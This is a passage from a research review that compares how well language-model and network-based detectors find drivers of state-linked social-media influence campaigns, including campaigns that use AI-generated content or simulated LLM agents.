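A precision of 3% would be unacceptable if a platform suspended every flagged account. Chan cites mistaken suspensions by platforms or regulators as a main reason for wanting more precise detectors. The model could still be useful as a first filter. Investigators would have about 26,000 accounts to examine instead of a million, and those would include 85% of the drivers. They would need other evidence to decide which accounts to act on.

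This is close to what Luceri and colleagues recommend. They warn that the model may flag legitimate users and miss real campaign drivers, who could then carry on. They advise using it only as part of a wider set of tools that examine behaviour, text and metadata.

Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. Luceri and colleagues list as a limitation that Twitter did not disclose how it labelled accounts. Addawood and colleagues had the same concern about the list of Russian trolls. They noted that some of their supposedly ordinary users might be bots missing from the list, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

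### Does the method work on new campaigns?

Luceri and colleagues conclude that language models can adapt to "more sophisticated and unseen campaigns". Their experiment did not test this for the fine-tuned models, which had all trained on earlier tweets from the same campaigns. The closest test was zero-shot prompting, which did no better than guessing.

Luceri and colleagues' evidence that older detectors fail on new campaigns is also weaker than it looks. The linguistic-cues detector did well on the Russian campaign of 2016 and less well on the other three, which they attribute to newer tactics. They do not say whether they retrained it for each campaign. If they did not, it was at a disadvantage against models trained on the same campaigns. If they did, the campaigns were no newer to it than to Llama 2, so the decline must have another cause. Language is an obvious candidate, because the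 detector's word lists are for English and the other campaigns came from Spanish- and Arabic-speaking countries.

The metadata model has the best scores but may be the least likely to transfer to other campaigns, because it can learn hashtags, sites and account names that only one campaign uses. Removing the training accounts from the test set does not prevent this.

The control data could make this even easier. The organic accounts share some hashtags with the drivers by design, but in the median campaign of the 26 released by Seckin and colleagues, they used only 31% of the drivers' hashtags. They also mentioned, replied to or retweeted only 17% of the accounts that the drivers did. Many hashtags and names therefore occur only among drivers, and a model can separate the groups by learning them.

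Dates may also indicate which group an account belongs to. In one file on Egypt and the UAE, the organic accounts posted on only 15% of the days on which drivers did. A hashtag about a particular event can therefore show when an account was active, and so whether it is probably a driver or an organic account. The drivers' tweets also span a longer time, which may make their lists of hashtags more varied. To reduce such effects, Seckin and colleagues suggest choosing drivers and organic accounts that were active over similar periods.

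Training the metadata model on three of the campaigns and testing it on the fourth would show how much it depends on such details. A more recent experiment, which changed the platform instead of the campaign, gives some idea of how much performance could drop. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, trained detectors on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts and tested them on its Reddit accounts. Two detectors that used the text of posts had AUCs of about 99% on Twitter, but 81% and 76% on Reddit.

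Tian and Rizoiu also found that a cut-off set on one platform may not work on another, even when the detector still ranks accounts well there. Their own detector, which uses only the times and types of posts, reached an AUC of 94% on Reddit after training on Twitter. But a cut-off set on Reddit flagged 99% of organic accounts on Twitter. Luceri and colleagues' content model also needs a cut-off, which they set using labelled tweets from the campaign under study, but nobody would have such labels yet for a new campaign.

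## Later tests on other campaigns and against other detectors

### Zero-shot prompting on five campaigns

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues retested zero-shot prompting on campaigns from China, Egypt, Iran, Russia and the UAE. They used data from Seckin and colleagues and, apparently, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is newer and larger than Llama 2. The model classified each post separately, and they counted an account as a driver if the model labeled most of its posts as part of a campaign.

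The average AUPRC was 35%, compared with 23% for guessing and 72% for TENSOR, the detector that Liu and colleagues developed themselves. The scores for each campaign, in per cent, were:

| Campaign | Guessing | Zero-shot prompting | TENSOR without a language model | TENSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 50.8 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 76.9 |
| China | 2.1 | 16.7 | 47.4 | 56.5 |
| Iran | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
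| Russia | 12.2 | 18.5 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| UAE | 33.9 | 41.9 | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| Average | 22.9 | 35.3 | 65.1 | 71.5 |

Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 41% for prompting, but the UAE entry behind that figure repeats the one for Egypt.

Prompting did better than guessing on all five campaigns, whereas Llama 2 had done no better than guessing in 2023. The newer model may be the reason, but the task was also easier. Llama 2 had to classify single tweets. In the later test, each verdict was based on dozens of posts, so it could be right even when many of the individual answers were wrong.

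TENSOR works mainly from posting times. It learns the usual rhythm of posting from all the accounts together, without labels, and gives a high score to accounts whose posting times are improbable. A language model then reads the account's posts and says whether it looks like a driver. TENSOR repeats this five times, turns the answers into an average T between 0 and 1, and adjusts the score:

final score = timing score × exp(T / 0.5)

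If two accounts have the same timing score but T is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, the first account's final score is about 1.5 times the second's.

The language model raised the average AUPRC by about six points. Its answers contained some real information, since replacing them with random numbers lowered the score slightly. But on their own the answers reached only 29%, compared with 35% from classifying posts one by one. Showing the model the whole timeline at once therefore did not help.

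The high score for posting times may partly reflect the drivers' longer records. In these samples, drivers averaged about 410 posts and organic accounts about 65. Liu and colleagues limited drivers to 100 posts a day, but the records still cover different periods.

Liu and colleagues did not retest the fine-tuned models, which had given the best results in 2023. The test of the metadata model would also be hard to repeat with the public data, because Seckin and colleagues replaced links and usernames with codes to protect privacy. The same link always has the same code, but two pages on one news site probably have different codes, so a model could no longer learn that a campaign promotes that site.

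### Adding expert knowledge

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *X-Troll*, that general language models were weak at this task. They tested the models on two Russian campaigns and a Chinese one about Xinjiang. In the zero-shot setting, GPT-4 had an F1 of 52%, and a LLaMA model they had fine-tuned had 54%.

They then tried to teach the models what experts look for. Specialists marked whom each of 586 posts targeted, whether it was positive or negative, and what persona the writer adopted. A second dataset had labels for propaganda techniques, such as emotionally loaded language. X-Troll trains a small set of extra weights for each kind of knowledge and learns how much to rely on each set.

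The best version, built on Google's Gemma model, reached an F1 of 65%, compared with 59% for Gemma with ordinary fine-tuning. The expert knowledge added about six points to LLaMA's score as well. With five labelled examples, the gain fell to between three and four points. An older system built on BERT, a much smaller language model, scored 69% with five examples, ahead of GPT-4's 62%.

These differences are uncertain because the data contained only 358 trolls, 31 of them from the Internet Research Agency. If the researchers used a fifth of the accounts for testing, as they did with their annotated data, the test set had about 70 trolls, and a few accounts could noticeably change the results.

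X-Troll also highlights the words behind each decision, which can help explain its mistakes. In one false alarm, it flagged an ordinary user who wrote about geopolitics in abstract terms such as "human civilization". A reviewer who sees those words can dismiss the flag more easily than one who sees only a score.

### Choosing better examples for the prompt

Few-shot prompting failed in 2023, when two hand-picked examples led Llama 2 to answer "False" almost every time. Kanakaris and colleagues developed a method that chooses the examples automatically. They say they designed it for data in which one class is rare, but it also addresses the weakness of the 2023 examples, which were about unrelated subjects.

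The method turns each tweet and the pattern of its retweets into a list of numbers. For a new tweet, it finds the most similar labelled cases and pairs each with the most similar case that has the opposite label. A tweet accusing Qatar of funding terrorism would bring up other tweets on that subject from both classes for the model to compare. In the experiments, the researchers simplified this by using the three most similar cases from each class.

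They tested the method on 10,228 tweets from the 2016 US election, using Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. The results, in per cent, were:

| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 53.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 |
| Six random | 30.5 | 68.2 | 42.1 | 75.3 |
| Six most similar | 37.1 | 83.1 | 51.3 | 83.6 |
| Three most similar from each class | 42.4 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 86.0 |

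Random examples made the model flag more tweets, both correctly and incorrectly, and lowered its F1. Similar examples from both classes improved every score. The best graph neural network in the comparison had an F1 of only 23%.

Network information helped in this test. When the researchers left out the description of how a tweet had spread, F1 fell from 57% to 49%. Without the text, it fell to 7%, so the network was useful only as a supplement. The description of the spread was also partly guesswork, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet, even if the user found it through someone else's retweet. The researchers reconstructed the likely paths from mentions and follower links. Where they couldn't identify a source this way, they picked one at random, favouring accounts with many followers.

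The main limitation is that the labels show whether a tweet was linked to fake or real news, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rather than whether it was part of an influence campaign. Sincere supporters and paid drivers can both share either kind of news. The method requires no training, but it still needs labelled cases. It may also need a large model. With the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the AUC stayed below 65% with one to eight examples, and precision never exceeded 15%.

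### Joining text and network

The 2023 study's combined model did worse than models that used only one kind of information. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) combined text and network information outside the language model instead of writing both into a prompt.

IOHunter starts with two descriptions of each account. A multilingual language model converts the account's posts into numbers and averages them. The second description records how many links the account has in the fused shared-behaviour network from Luceri's earlier work. A step called cross-attention then lets each description determine how much the features of the other count:

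weights for the text features = ReLU(A × network features + a)

weights for the network features = ReLU(B × text features + b)

The model learns A, B, a and b during training. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the network description can switch off text features that are unhelpful for a particular kind of account, and the text can switch off network features in the same way. IOHunter multiplies the features by these weights and joins the results. A graph neural network then combines each account's features with those of accounts up to two links away to estimate whether the account is a driver.

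Minici and colleagues tested this on campaigns from six countries and measured macro-F1. IOHunter averaged 96.4%, compared with 85.7% for a text-only model. A graph neural network given both descriptions side by side scored 88.8%, hardly more than the 88.5% IOHunter reached without text. In the 2023 result, too, simply adding a second kind of information brought little benefit.

The results for each country, in per cent, show where cross-attention made a difference. The last column is for a version of IOHunter that trained only on the other five countries:

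| Country | Share of drivers | Side by side | IOHunter | IOHunter, trained on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35.7 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 83.9 |
| Cuba | 2.3 | 85.2 | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| Russia | 38.4 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Venezuela | 10.6 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 91.0 |
| Iran | 32.2 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 72.8 |
| China | 3.3 | 66.4 | 92.9 | 58.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from Cuba and China, where drivers were rarest. The simpler model's scores there varied by about 20 points between runs, which suggests that it sometimes failed to learn the task. In the other four countries, it scored within about two points of IOHunter. Cross-attention seems to have made training more reliable when there were few drivers and to have made little difference otherwise.

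Minici and colleagues did not include the Llama 2 method in their comparison. Their scores are not comparable with those from 2023, because they used different samples and a different measure. They also split accounts at random, whereas the 2023 study tested on later tweets, which is a harder test if a campaign changes over time.

Minici and colleagues report that IOHunter also did well with few labels, reaching a macro-F1 of about 80% for the UAE, Cuba and Venezuela with 0.1% of the training data. But 0.1% would be about three accounts for Venezuela and less than one for Russia, so the researchers must have used larger samples or made sure that the samples included both classes. The result shows that IOHunter can learn from very few labels, but not how many an investigator would need.

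### Campaigns that a detector has not seen

The last column of the table addresses whether a detector works on a country it wasn't trained on, a question the 2023 study left open for its fine-tuned models. Without any training on the new country, IOHunter's average fell from 96% to 79%. For China it fell to 58%, while a detector that flagged nobody would score about 49%. Adding the 0.1% sample from the new country raised the average to 83%.

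Even these scores may be too favourable, because all six datasets come from the same archive and Seckin and colleagues chose the organic accounts in the same way for each. If a model learns to recognise drivers by their longer records, that cue will transfer from one country to the next but will be useless on a real platform.

Other detectors' F1 scores fall more than IOHunter's when they are tested on a state actor they weren't trained on. In Tian and Rizoiu (2026), *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, standard detectors had an average F1 of 84% to 92% on the state actor they were trained on and 52% to 55% on another. IOHunter may lose less because it was trained on five countries at once.

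Behaviour might transfer between campaigns better than text, since slogans and subjects change. Ezzeddine and colleagues had argued that behaviour would also be harder to fake. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Beyond Content* that behaviour identified trolls on Reddit more accurately than text did. They studied 12,064 users, including 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, and estimated how likely each user was to start a thread, comment, reply or wait in a given situation.

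A classifier that used these habits had a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one that used the text. The gap was much larger for new accounts, with scores of 91.4% and 74.2% after only three actions. Trolls often began by starting several threads, while new users usually began by replying to others. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers shortened ordinary users' histories to match the trolls'.

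This is good evidence that behaviour can expose a driver before there is much text to read. But the text classifier was not a fine-tuned large language model, and all the trolls came from one organisation. Eighteen of the 99 trolls also behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest. Schneider and colleagues did not test whether the habits of Russian trolls help find drivers from other countries.

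### Campaigns that use AI

All of these tests used campaigns from 2021 or earlier, because Twitter's archive ends there and the election and Reddit data are older. The campaigns therefore predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. This is a serious gap because Luceri and colleagues had given AI-written propaganda as a reason for their 2023 study and called the challenge of detecting it "almost insurmountable". Their experiment could not show whether Llama 2 would recognise such propaganda.

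According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), Microsoft's threat analysts found in 2024 that several groups had tried AI-generated content and then returned to proven methods, such as simple edits and putting trusted logos on false information.

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) adapted the shared-behaviour network to TikTok. They analysed about 793,000 US election videos from August and September 2024, looking for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, linked to the same sites or posted at nearly the same times.

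Identical hashtag sequences exposed a group of 68 accounts in August. Their usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name, and the accounts posted within five minutes of one another. More than a third of their videos had AI-generated voices, of nine types. The researchers think the variety was meant to avoid detection.

Comparing video transcripts revealed no suspicious groups, so detectors that rely on text may miss coordinated accounts. Hashtags, which were part of the best model's input in 2023, remained useful. The researchers checked the groups by hand and had no list of accounts known to drive campaigns, so they could not calculate precision or recall. Some of the groups were selling merchandise to supporters of both parties or promoting stock-market videos, so coordination alone does not prove political manipulation.

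AI could also run a campaign's accounts. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi, Luceri and colleagues simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. The campaign agents wrote much more alike than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.89 to 0.91 against about 0.62. They also shared the same posts more often. Telling the campaign agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy.

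If real AI campaigns behave like this, detectors that look for shared behaviour could still find them. But Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector on the simulation or tell the campaign agents to hide. The agents also had nearly the same instructions, which probably explains some of the similarity in their writing. An operator could give each agent a different personality and tell it to avoid copying the others.

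In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) inserted campaigns written by GPT into real streams of posts and tested several detectors of AI-generated text. The best detector used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is far smaller than Llama 2. Grimme then recovered the planted campaigns by grouping the flagged messages by user, time and topic.

The method found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US election. Nobody knows which of those posts came from a campaign, so this test cannot show how often the method was right. Signs of AI in a text are weak evidence of a campaign on their own, because many ordinary people also use AI to write and a campaign can still employ human writers. Most of the evidence has to come from the pattern across users, times and topics.
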